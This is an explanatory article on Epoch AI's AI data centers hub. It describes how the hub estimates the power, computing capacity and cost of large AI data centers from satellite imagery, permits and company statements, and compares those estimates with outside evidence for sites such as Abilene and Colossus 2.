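# Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub

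## What the hub records and how it differs from Epoch's earlier database

The AI data centers hub is an open database of the world's largest facilities for training and running artificial intelligence systems. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, launched it on November 4, 2025 as the Frontier Data Centers Hub and now labels it "AI data centers". Epoch uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate how much electrical power each site's computers can use, how much computation they can perform and what the site cost to build, with a date for each estimate. Ben Cottier, a senior researcher, leads the project, according to his Epoch AI staff page.

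Companies tend to announce an AI data center's total planned capacity as a single large figure and then spend years building it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) attributes some of the confusion about capacity to this practice, because the sites open in stages that companies do not always spell out. For example, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that, of the eight buildings planned for the campus that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, one was running in late September 2025 and two at the end of that year. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch, said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that industry insiders have a lot of proprietary data that many others lack, and that this made a public resource worth building.

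### Power, computing capacity, owners and users

Epoch AI treats nearby buildings that run AI chips as one AI data center if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator. "Nearby" usually means less than 10 km apart, though Epoch sets no hard limit. A single hall and an eight-building campus each count as one entry, so the number of sites is a poor guide to how much computing capacity the hub covers. The buildings at a site need not share a network, so one training run may not be able to use all the chips there.

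These buildings use more power in a given space than ordinary data centers. A standard Nvidia rack of 72 AI chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in other data centers, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The cooling equipment stands outdoors and is visible in satellite images, so Epoch usually estimates power first and uses that to estimate computing capacity and cost.

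The hub uses two power figures. IT power is the capacity available to servers, networking and storage. Total facility power adds what the site needs for cooling, lighting and other overhead. The sample entry for Abilene in Epoch AI's *Records*, dated March 2026, lists 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of total facility power. The ratio of total facility power to IT power, here 1.4, is the site's peak PUE (power usage effectiveness at full capacity).

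Epoch's launch post headlined total facility power, and it used that measure when it expected five sites to reach 1 GW in 2026. Epoch now headlines IT power, so the old and new figures cannot be compared directly. It normally assumes that total facility power is 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power, which means a site with 1 GW of total facility power has about 710 to 830 MW of IT power. For example, Epoch's November 2025 explainer expected Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to need 3.3 GW, while Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects 2,263 MW of IT power. The second figure is nearly a third lower, but much of the gap is probably overhead rather than a cut to the project.

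Both measures describe capacity, which is more than a site draws. Epoch AI puts average consumption at typically 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. The latest version of the hub's page gives 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of total facility power for 99 sites. If the 60–80% range holds across all of them, they consume roughly 12 to 16 GW on average. Epoch is a little careless about this distinction in its summary, which describes Colossus 2, a Memphis site that belongs to SpaceXAI (xAI when the hub launched), as "drawing" 1,246 MW, although that figure is the site's capacity.

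Epoch measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100 is an Nvidia chip with a theoretical peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and a site's H100e is the number of H100s that would match the combined peak of all its chips. This lets Epoch compare Google's and Amazon's chips with Nvidia's. The unit doesn't account for memory or networking, which also affect how much useful work a chip does. A site with more power doesn't always have more computing capacity. In late 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana had more IT power than Abilene (1,037 MW against 824 MW) but less computing capacity (818,000 H100e against 1,019,000).

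A data center's campus and chips can have different owners, and another company may use the chips. At Abilene, Crusoe owns the campus, and Epoch records Oracle as the chip owner and OpenAI as the user. A dataset that Epoch published in June 2026 with an analysis of record-holding sites lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic, a rival AI developer, as its user. Companies often keep such rental deals secret, so the user is harder to establish than the owner.

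### What an entry contains

The hub consists of three linked tables. The data centers table has one row per site, with its location, owner, users and latest estimates. The timelines table contains the dated snapshots those estimates are based on. It has 576 snapshots for 96 sites, an average of six per site. Each snapshot gives power, computing capacity and cost, along with a note on the state of construction. In March 2026, for example, Epoch's researchers declined to count Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene as fully operational, partly because fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the two buildings already running.

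The chip quantities table has 248 rows, each for one type of chip at one site on one date. One row lists 100,800 Nvidia B300 chips at Abilene on May 23, 2026. The researchers noticed that the chillers were slightly larger than those on otherwise identical buildings. They inferred that the number of servers was the same but each used a little more power, which fitted the B300 and the timing of its sales. Epoch tags both the chip type and the number in that row as an "Estimate" rather than a "Company disclosure", the only other possible tag.

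The hub labels each owner and user "confident", "likely" or "speculative". Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026), for instance, lists Google as the chip owner and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, as only the speculative user. Many fields are blank. Epoch names an owner for 86 of the 96 sites, a user for 71, investors for 10 and construction companies for 6. It estimates water use in only 84 of the 576 snapshots.

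A "current" figure may also be partly a forecast whose date has passed. On September 10, 2026, Oracle said that six of Abilene's eight buildings, with 618 MW, had gone to the customer, but it gave no date for the last two. Epoch dated those to November 1 by assuming that Building 8 would take seven months from a similar stage, as Building 3 had. The latest satellite image in the entry is from July. A quarter of the 824 MW that Epoch lists as current IT power therefore depends on an assumed pace of work.

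Readers can follow this reasoning because Epoch links every site to a public spreadsheet with its calculations. Epoch also provides a satellite viewer. The one for Abilene, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2025), marks buildings, the substation, on-site and backup power, and cooling equipment. The documentation, Epoch AI's *Frontier Data Centers* (2025), offers the data as a CSV file under a Creative Commons Attribution license, which lets anyone reuse and redistribute it with credit.

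### Which sites qualify, and how much of the world they cover

Epoch mostly restricts the hub to data centers that began operating in 2024 or later. It includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion, so in practice the hub covers only two or three years into the future. The size threshold is roughly 100 MW of IT power at full buildout, but Epoch sets it lower outside the United States to get a better global balance.

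A campus outside the United States can qualify at a smaller size than one inside it, so a count of sites by country understates the American lead. The hub also does not cover everything companies have promised, because an announcement alone does not qualify a project.

Coverage is the share of the world's deployed AI computing capacity located at the hub's sites. Epoch estimates it by dividing the H100e operating at those sites by the H100e of all AI chips sold, allowing about three months between sale and use. The sales total comes from Epoch's Chip Sales database, which is based on financial reports and analyst estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. For March 31, 2026, Epoch divided 5.2 million operational H100e by 20.2 million sold through 2025, which gives 26%.

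At launch the hub covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e then delivered worldwide, a share Epoch put at about 15%. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* (2026) counts 75 sites as of August 4, 2026, and its *AI data centers* lists 86 sites and 44% coverage for September 16. The hub had 96 sites in late November, and Epoch has since added three. Epoch's *Methodology* gives the newest coverage estimate, 46% as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

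The interval is so wide that the hub might cover less than a third of the world's AI computing capacity or more than three quarters of it, and the change from 44% to 46% is far too small to matter given that uncertainty. The rise since launch is more meaningful, but it reflects both newly found sites and growth at sites already in the hub. Epoch looks for the largest sites first, so the hub covers much more than 46% of capacity at the biggest sites and much less at small ones. Epoch warns that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of capacity.

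### The GPU clusters database

Epoch's earlier GPU clusters database, originally called "AI Supercomputers", was an attempt to map the world's AI hardware, mainly through web searches. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that does most AI computing.) The database has over 500 entries. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the researchers searched Google for terms such as "GPU cluster", covering 2019 to 2025, and used the language model GPT-4o to extract every system mentioned in the articles. They added systems from public lists such as Top500, a ranking of supercomputers, and then looked up chips, owners and dates by hand.

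This method works only when owners or reporters have written about a system. Google says little publicly about where it installs its own AI chips, so the older database has few of them. The hub's mid-2026 data includes more than a dozen Google sites, because cooling towers are visible from above even if the owner hasn't announced them.

Each entry in the hub is a site, and its figures change as construction continues. An entry in the older database is a cluster at a single point in time, typically the day it first became operational; after a major upgrade, Epoch AI creates a new entry and links it to the old one. To enter the older database, a cluster needed at least 1% of the performance of the largest known cluster at the time. Epoch fixed this threshold at 1,000 H100s for systems after 2024. The hub's threshold of 100 MW of IT power is roughly a hundred times higher, since that much power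 supports about 120,000 H100e at Abilene's ratio of chips to power. Even with its low threshold, the older database covered only an estimated 10–20% of global capacity as of March 2025.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., April 2025) is the main research paper to come out of the earlier database. It fitted trends to 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they started up between 2019 and early 2025. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. About half of that growth came from more chips (1.6 times as many each year) and half from better ones (1.6 times the performance per chip). Each year, hardware cost rose 1.9-fold and power needs doubled, even though performance per watt improved by about a third. The leader in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, about $7 billion of hardware and a power requirement of about 300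 MW.

Pilz and colleagues also found that companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and that the United States held about 75% of total performance and China 15%. They calculated that if the growth continued, the leading system in June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 GW of power. They thought power was the most likely of these to run short.

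The growth rates are more reliable than the overall coverage of 10–20% suggests, because the dataset included about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. Still, the paper's narrow interval for performance growth (2.4-fold to 2.7-fold a year) reflects scatter among the systems the researchers found and does not account for large ones they missed. The shares by country and sector are less reliable. The researchers believed their sample was broadly representative, but said that public reporting was uneven across companies, sectors and types of hardware.

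Epoch AI now marks the GPU clusters database as deprecated and sends readers to the hub for data on individual sites. The older dataset is still better for the years before 2024 and for university and government machines too small for the hub. The hub is much better for what is running at the largest sites now and what should open there in the next two or three years. A question that spans both periods, such as whether growth has sped up, needs more care. The paper's nine-month doubling time is for the 16-bit performance of the top ten systems, while the seven-month doubling time Epoch later found in the hub is for the 8-bit capacity of the single largest site, so the difference is not by itself evidence that growth has sped up.

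## How images, permits and company statements become estimates

Because outsiders can't count the chips inside an AI data center, Epoch's researchers study the parts of a site that are hard to hide, mainly its cooling and power equipment, and the documents that builders have to file.

### Finding a site

Epoch AI usually first learns of a site from company announcements, news stories, social media, other databases or its own GPU clusters database. For instance, the researchers first read about Amazon data centers in Mississippi in The New York Times. After reading that some of these were in Madison County, they searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that could be data centers. They confirmed that it was an Amazon site because the buildings matched those at one they had already identified in Indiana. They also find sites by accident.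 While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about.

A huge flat-roofed building may also be a warehouse or a factory, so Epoch identifies modern AI data centers by the combination of cooling units, backup generators and a substation. The cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, around the building or on its roof. Backup generators are also rectangular and stand in rows beside the building, but they have no visible fans, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, whose author also worked on the hub. A substation in the United States looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables, while in China it is often inside a building. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is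 probably a warehouse.

According to the Federation's report, analysts probably can't find data centers in images without some idea of where to look. The Mississippi search began with the name of a county, which fits that view.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The cheapest evidence is free satellite images from Sentinel-2, a European program. A new image is available roughly every three days, though clouds can obscure the site. Each pixel is 10 meters across, which is detailed enough to show when land was cleared or a roof was finished, but far too coarse to show a cooling fan.

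To count fans, Epoch needs images with pixels of 30 cm or less. It buys existing images from vendors such as Airbus and Vantor, and sometimes orders new ones. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars, so Epoch has few for each site. It lists five for Abilene, where construction began in mid-2024.

Ordinary satellite images don't show the inside of a finished building or how fast its fans are turning. In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, the lead author of *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, argued that images were of limited use for tracking computing power because the number of chips, their type and their power use are hard to work out from them. Epoch's cooling model partly solves the problem for power use, but it doesn't help identify the type of chip, which Epoch has to get from companies or infer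 from sales.

Drones can get closer, and thermal cameras can show whether equipment is giving off heat. *Vulcan Weekly Research*, a report by SynMax, which sells such monitoring, includes thermal images of the first two buildings at Abilene with all their heat exchangers warm. SynMax calls this definitive evidence of live AI work. Unlike a photograph of a finished building, the thermal images are good evidence that computers were running, but they don't show how many or what they were doing.

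Permits are most useful for learning what a developer plans to build. Data centers normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel backup generators pollute. The permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each, and the application may include blueprints and the number of buildings. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak power, but Epoch warns that it is sometimes much lower, increasingly so at the largest sites.

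Counting diesel generators would mislead at Abilene, because Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025) describes gas turbines as the intended backup for the data halls. Lockwood's online notes on the campus record a January 2025 application for a 360.5 MW gas plant, less than a third of the 1.2 GW planned for the site. A permit also doesn't prove what has been installed. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis in April 2025, when xAI's permits covered 15.

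Building permits, tax agreements and other local filings can give dates and sizes before there is much to photograph. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) covers a Microsoft site where images showed only land clearing and the type of cooling was unknown. Epoch still projects that the first building will open on September 17, 2027, because a filing gives that as the completion date for an office and data hall. Such filings are scarcer in some countries. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which covers a Chinese site, cites images, the cooling model, company disclosures and chip data, but no regulatory filings.

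Company statements are often the only direct source for the number and type of chips, but they can overstate construction progress. Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman data center were complete. The Federation's report compares this with an image taken 18 days earlier, which shows unfinished foundations. The steel was only nearing completion around August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but an analyst who relied on the announcement would have dated the steel's completion months too early.

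### Deciding when a building is operational

Epoch AI uses the completion of a building's roof to estimate when the building starts operating. By default, it assumes that operations begin 150 days later, which allows time to finish the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch doesn't count the building as operational until there is evidence of both.

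Epoch AI's entry for Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, shows why the exception is needed. The roof of Building 2 was complete by about March 2024, so the default would have put the start of operations in August. But in late July the building had only three cooling towers. Epoch instead chose November 19, when work on the towers looked just finished.

Epoch departs from the default when it has more specific evidence. It dates Building 2 at Abilene to December 24, 2025, the completion date in a Texas state filing, and images from before and after are consistent with that date. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete by late March 2026, but on April 22 Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which suggested that only the first two buildings were running. Epoch therefore allowed another month and dated Buildings 3 and 4 to May 23.

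These dates can look more exact than they are. Some companies call a site operational when it first draws power, while others wait until a computing cluster is online. SynMax cites a report by Industrial Information Resources, a market research firm, that put Abilene's first two buildings online on July 31, 2025. Epoch's date is about two months later for Building 1 and almost five months later for Building 2. Epoch is trying to date full operation, which could explain some of the gap.

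### From cooling equipment to power

The cooling model works because almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, and the site needs enough equipment to remove it. Epoch collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical relationships between their capacity and features visible from above, such as the number of fans, the fans' diameter and the unit's floor area.

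The type of equipment matters too. An air-cooled chiller blows air over refrigerant coils and has many small fans. A cooling tower evaporates water and has a few large ones. Epoch uses a different model for each, then applies these formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lights, which makes the required cooling capacity somewhat larger than the IT power. For peak PUE, Epoch assumes 1.2 at sites run by hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 elsewhere, unless it has better evidence. The lower default reflects hyperscalers' greater efficiency. Google's average PUE was 1.09 in 2025, while an industry survey found an average of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW or more. Peak PUE should be a little higher than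 average PUE because cooling needs more power on hot days.

One building at Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch's model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document expresses the capacity as a flow of 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts of heat:

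144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. That is impressive for a measurement from orbit, but the comparison tests only the estimate of cooling capacity. The hub lists 79 MW of IT power for each building at Omaha. Getting from 210.5 MW to 79 MW would require a cooling overhead of about 2.7, far more than power supplies and lights could account for. Epoch must have had other reasons for the lower figure, but the entry's text doesn't give them. The match with the permit is therefore no evidence that the 79 MW figure is right.

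### From power to chips, and back

If Epoch knows the number and type of chips at a site, it can estimate power without looking at the cooling. It regards this method as more trustworthy, but the information is harder to get. Epoch AI separates the power used by the chips alone, by the servers that contain them, by all the IT equipment and by the whole facility. The formula starts from the servers:

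IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14, which Epoch calls the IT overhead, covers equipment outside the AI servers, such as the switches that connect them. Epoch set it after consulting experts and studying an Nvidia reference design, and uses it for every type of chip.

The estimate for Colossus 2 applies the formula to a company statement. In its filing to sell shares, SpaceX described a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors with "approximately 210 megawatts of compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) takes "compute power" to mean server power. Multiplying 210 MW by 1.14 gives 239 MW, the IT power that the hub lists for October 2025. An image from September showed 121 air-cooled chillers, which Epoch thought could support about 200 MW. That is close enough to make the company's account believable, but it doesn't confirm what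 SpaceX meant by "compute power".

More often Epoch knows the power and has to work toward the chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers processors, memory and networking inside the servers. Epoch calculates it from data sheets for Nvidia chips. For other companies' servers it uses a combined factor of 1.74 for both overheads, taken from Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. Epoch therefore assumes that servers with Google's and Amazon's own chips have overheads similar to those of Nvidia's servers.

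Epoch's formula also depends on which chips a site uses. When this hasn't been disclosed, Epoch infers it from its estimates of which chips each company owned over time, assuming that chips enter service one quarter after they are sold. For example, Epoch assumes that a Google site that opened in early 2026 uses a mix of two generations of Google's TPU chips, v6e and v7, and that a Microsoft site running by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200.

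The chips that Epoch assumes a building will use have a large effect on its estimates. Epoch gives all five of Google's buildings at Omaha, including two it only expects to be built, the same 79 MW of IT power. But the first adds about 40,000 H100e to the site's total, while the fifth, projected for July 2028, adds about 401,000 because Epoch assumes Google will use different chips there.

Some of the chip ownership estimates come from the hub itself. Epoch estimated how many chips xAI owned by studying xAI's data centers, and did the same in part for Amazon. Using those totals to infer what is inside the same data centers would be circular, so Epoch uses only the parts of the ownership data that don't depend on the hub.

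Once Epoch has the type and number of chips, it can convert their combined peak performance to H100e. Nvidia's data sheets usually list twice the performance that most users can get, because the figures apply only when the chip can skip certain calculations involving zeros ("sparsity"), so Epoch halves those figures.

Chip names can cause much larger errors. Crusoe (2025) announced that each Abilene building could operate "up to 50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". Taken literally, that means 50,000 racks with 3.6 million chips, which would need over 5 GW. Epoch has found that people in the industry usually mean individual chips when they use such phrases, and it checks other sources to be sure.

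### From power to cost

Epoch estimates cost with a much simpler model, multiplying IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt. Of that, $26 billion is for servers and networking ("compute") and $12 billion is for buildings, land and utility works ("construction").

Nearly all of the apparent 14% fall in cost per gigawatt since Epoch AI's launch post comes from a change of unit. The post gave $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. A gigawatt of servers needs 1.14 GW of IT power, so that is equivalent to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Epoch's typical cost per gigawatt of total facility power has stayed at about $30 billion.

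Epoch AI has also published a cost model of a typical 1 GW American data center. Its server and network prices come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and its construction costs come from an index by the consultancy Turner & Townsend, plus a premium for liquid cooling. The model assumes that every server is a GB200 NVL72 and that all power comes from the grid. On-site generation would probably raise construction costs.

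Epoch uses the same cost per watt for every type of chip and every date because the price of AI chips per watt has been almost flat. This is reasonable for an average, but the cost column is then mostly the power column converted to dollars. For example, Epoch's $6.4 billion estimate for Huawei's Horinger site is 170 MW multiplied by the standard rate, even though the site uses Huawei's chips and is in Inner Mongolia. The figures also don't show when an owner pays, since loans can spread payments over many years.

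### Two buildings at Abilene

The steps below work through the whole calculation for the first two buildings at Abilene, as they stood from late December 2025 until May 2026. The results match those in Epoch AI's published record.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 2 buildings × 103 MW | 206 MW |
| Total facility power | 206 MW × 1.4 | 288 MW |
| Peak performance | 100,800 chips × 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second | 5.04 × 10²⁰ per second |
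| Computing capacity | 5.04 × 10²⁰ ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ (the H100's peak) | about 255,000 H100e |
| Cost | 0.206 GW × about $37.9 billion | $7.8 billion |

The starting figure of 103 MW per building matches a figure Crusoe reported, so the cooling model is mainly a check at this site. The chip count implies about 1.8 kW of server power per chip, or 129 kW for a rack of 72, which is plausible because these racks are known to use over 100 kW. The cost consists of $5.38 billion for compute and $2.42 billion for construction.

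The peak PUE of 1.4 is less certain. *Powering progress* (Chan, 2025) gives Crusoe's target as 1.2 to 1.3. If that is an annual average, a peak of 1.4 is plausible in the Texas summer. Using a peak of 1.3 would lower the estimate of total facility power from 288 MW to 268 MW without changing the estimates of IT power, computing capacity or cost.

Epoch has six figures for total facility power at Abilene, some reported directly and others derived from the cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 MW per building, so the highest is 37% above the lowest. After comparing them, Epoch chose 147 MW, near the bottom of the range, because it judged that value the most trustworthy and consistent. The published record works out to 144 MW, a negligible difference.

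Crusoe announced 1.2 GW for eight buildings in Abilene, or 150 MW each. *Abilene Data Center Development*, a project page by Mortenson, the contractor that built the substations, describes a 200 MW substation and a 1 GW substation, which also add up to 1.2 GW. The gas plant's capacity needs more interpretation, because 360.5 MW would be about 180 MW per building if Crusoe sized the plant for the first two buildings, but only 45 MW per building if it was for all eight.

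The smaller substation's capacity doesn't quite match the power estimates either. Epoch's notes for September 2025 describe the substation as enough for both of the first buildings, but the buildings' estimated total facility power is 288 MW. Mortenson expanded the substation in 2024, which may have raised its capacity, and the buildings may have drawn less than their peak. The construction magazine ENR reports that the builders added the gas plant because 200 MW would not have been enough for the project. The larger substation's first transformer went live on December 19, 2025, five days before Epoch's date for Building 2.

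Oracle's September 2026 figure of 618 MW for six buildings, or exactly 103 MW each, has since given the estimate of IT power some support. But Oracle and Crusoe may both have been quoting the same design specification. If so, their agreement confirms how much IT power the buildings were designed to support but is not a separate measurement.

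## How the estimates fare against outside evidence

Few AI data centers have a published cooling capacity, so Epoch AI has had little data for testing its cooling model. Its estimates were nearly exact in the two cases where it obtained a true value, apparently including the towers at Omaha. When Epoch compared the model's estimates with other figures, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of those figures. Epoch also expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

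The 77–118% range does not come from a fully independent test. Epoch says in a note that the largest error used to be bigger and that it then tuned the model, partly on the reference data, so those data no longer show how well the model will do on new cases. Some of the reference values are also estimates. Manufacturers' specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two either way, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, but Epoch hasn't seen errors that large in practice.

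The factor of 1.4 is therefore the better guide to the error at a new site. The hub lists Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta campus at 636 MW of IT power, so the factor gives a range of about 450 to 890 MW, with a one in five chance that the true value is outside it. With errors of that size, small differences in rank between sites mean little.

### The dispute over Colossus 2

On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk announced on X that Colossus 2 was operational as the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and would grow to 1.5 GW in April. Epoch responded two days later that the site was running but probably wouldn't reach 1 GW until May. Epoch wrote that the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), 3DTested's copy of a Tom's Hardware article, includes both posts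 and puts the cooling capacity at 350 MW.

SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February, gave its own figures for Colossus 2 in *S-1/A#2* (2026), an amended registration document from June, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The company said it had brought two clusters online there. The first, with 210 MW of "compute power", took 91 days. The second, with 110,000 GB300 processors and 220 MW, took 64 days. SpaceX expected the next phase to add at least 220,000 processors and over 400 MW.

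According to SpaceX, only 430 MW was online several months after Musk announced a gigawatt. Adding Epoch's usual allowances for networking and cooling gives a total facility power of 590 to 690 MW.

SpaceX still said in the filing that it was the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". It reported 1.0 GW as of March 31, 2026, but for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 combined. This figure, which SpaceX calls "Nameplate Compute Draw", is the number of installed GPUs multiplied by the all-in power draw of each. It excludes cooling, and SpaceX cautions that it doesn't represent actual consumption. A company can reasonably count chips once they are installed, whereas Epoch waits for evidence that they can run. That difference may explain some of the disagreement, but Musk had said the cluster was operational.

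The filing is weaker support for Epoch's count of 350 MW. SpaceX didn't say when either cluster came online, so Epoch AI inferred the dates by matching the descriptions to satellite images, placing the 210 MW cluster in October 2025 and the 220 MW cluster in April 2026. If those dates are right, the site had 239 MW of IT power in January, which 350 MW of cooling could easily support. But if the 64 days began when the October cluster was finished, the next cluster would have been ready in late December. The site would then have had about 490 MW of IT power in January, and Epoch's cooling count would have been too low by a factor of about 1.4. On either timeline, Colossus 2 was well short of a gigawatt in January.

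Epoch has since used the filing in its entry, so their agreement is no longer an independent check. The entry for June 15, 2026 treats the next phase as complete and lists 946 MW of IT power, which is SpaceX's figure of about 830 MW multiplied by the usual 1.14. Epoch's own calculations supported slightly lower figures, about 850 MW based on the cooling equipment and about 900 MW based on the gas turbines.

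SpaceX's combined totals for the two sites provide a partly separate test of Epoch's estimates. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists 340 MW of IT power for the older site, which brings Epoch's combined figure for early April to 830 MW, 17% below the 1.0 GW that SpaceX reported for the end of March. Epoch's combined figure had risen to 1,286 MW by mid-June. The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* cites 1.4 GW from SpaceX's second-quarter report, 9% more than Epoch's mid-June figure. SpaceX's totals are modestly higher both times, as one would expect if it counts chips earlier than Epoch does.

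### Other trackers at the same sites

Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, and SemiAnalysis, which sells access to its data center model, follow the power supply at Colossus 2. According to Cleanview, the site had no utility power, so its turbines limited how much power it could draw for sustained periods. Cleanview estimated that 59 turbines with about 1.3 GW of capacity were visible in mid-May 2026. Dividing that capacity by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives about 930 MW of IT power, close to Epoch's turbine-based figure for June.

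Cleanview and Epoch could have made the same mistakes, since both worked from images of the turbines. Still, the count makes it plausible that Colossus 2 passed 1 GW of total facility power around May, as Epoch had predicted in January. If the hub's late-November figure of 1,246 MW of IT power is right, SpaceX must have added generation or obtained grid power since May, because a site of that size needs at least 1.5 GW at full load.

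SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* (2025) described seven 35 MW turbines (245 MW in total) operating at the old power plant, and about 460 MW of turbines in operation or under construction. Epoch lists 239 MW of IT power for October 2025, which would need roughly 290 to 330 MW at full load. The two accounts are consistent if a few more turbines had started up by then.

Cleanview and Epoch give different dates for Abilene. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* relies on Crusoe's announcement that the first two buildings were operational 12 months after vertical construction began in September 2024. Epoch initially took a similar view, describing both buildings as "likely fully operational" in the caption of a September 26, 2025, image in its launch post. It later changed the date for Building 2 to December 24, which adds three months to a one-year build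 and matters to anyone comparing construction speeds.

Rankings also depend on where a tracker draws the boundary of a site and which capacity it counts, so two lists can differ without either being wrong. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* compares SemiAnalysis's list of the largest campuses with Epoch's. SemiAnalysis ranks Google's clusters around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio, highest. It estimates that the Columbus cluster has over 1 GW of capacity, about half of it for AI. Epoch splits both clusters into several entries and counts only AI chips, so neither cluster appears among its five largest sites.

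### The forecasts of November 2025

When Epoch launched the hub, it forecast the months in which five sites would probably pass 1 GW of total facility power. It also gave opening and completion dates for Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. The table below converts the hub's current IT power figures to total facility power, using a peak PUE of 1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and 1.4 for Colossus 2 and Abilene.

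| Milestone | Forecast in November 2025 | What the hub's data now show | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle passes 1 GW | January 2026 | 751 MW in December 2025; 1,092 MW on March 23, 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 passes 1 GW | February 2026 | 686 MW on April 6, 2026; 1,324 MW on June 15 | 2–4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta (then "Microsoft Fayetteville") passes 1 GW | March 2026, "borderline" | 763 MW since June 14, 2026; no further growth projected | No date projected |
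| Meta Prometheus passes 1 GW | May 2026 | 811 MW on November 30, 2026; 1,042 MW projected for July 2027 | 14 months |
| Stargate Abilene passes 1 GW | July 2026 | 865 MW in October 2026; 1,154 MW on November 1 | 4 months |
| Fairwater Wisconsin opens its first phase | March 2026 | April 16, 2026 | 1 month |
| Fairwater Wisconsin is complete | September 2027 | Second quarter of 2028 (projected) | 7–9 months |

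Every forecast was too early. Epoch expected five sites to reach 1 GW in 2026, and by its current figures three had done so by the end of November. The count depends partly on the assumed PUE. With a PUE of 1.2 instead of 1.4, Abilene would have about 989 MW and wouldn't count. Raising the PUE of the two sites that fell short to 1.4 wouldn't add to the count, because Prometheus would pass 1 GW in January 2027 instead of July and Fairwater Atlanta would still have only 890 MW.

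Some of this optimism arises because Epoch AI dated each milestone to the earliest point when it expected a site to reach 1 GW, which leaves little room for delays. But Epoch also seems to have overestimated the size of some projects. Epoch's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* counts all four of Microsoft's known buildings there as operational, so slow construction can't explain the shortfall. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch doesn't know whether Microsoft will be the tenant.

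The table compares old forecasts with Epoch's current estimates, which are not always observations. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* bases the March date for New Carlisle on how long earlier buildings took to open. Epoch moved its date for the last two buildings at Abilene from July to November, according to its *Changelog*, and the November date also rests on an assumed pace of work.

Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* dates the start of operations at Fairwater Atlanta to October 2025, which matches the hub's entry, although Epoch may have used that announcement. Epoch's forecast for Colossus 2 has also held up well. When the hub launched, Epoch expected the site to have the most computing capacity in 2026, with 1.4 million H100e, and at the end of November it ranked the site first with 1,475,000.

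### Errors and revisions

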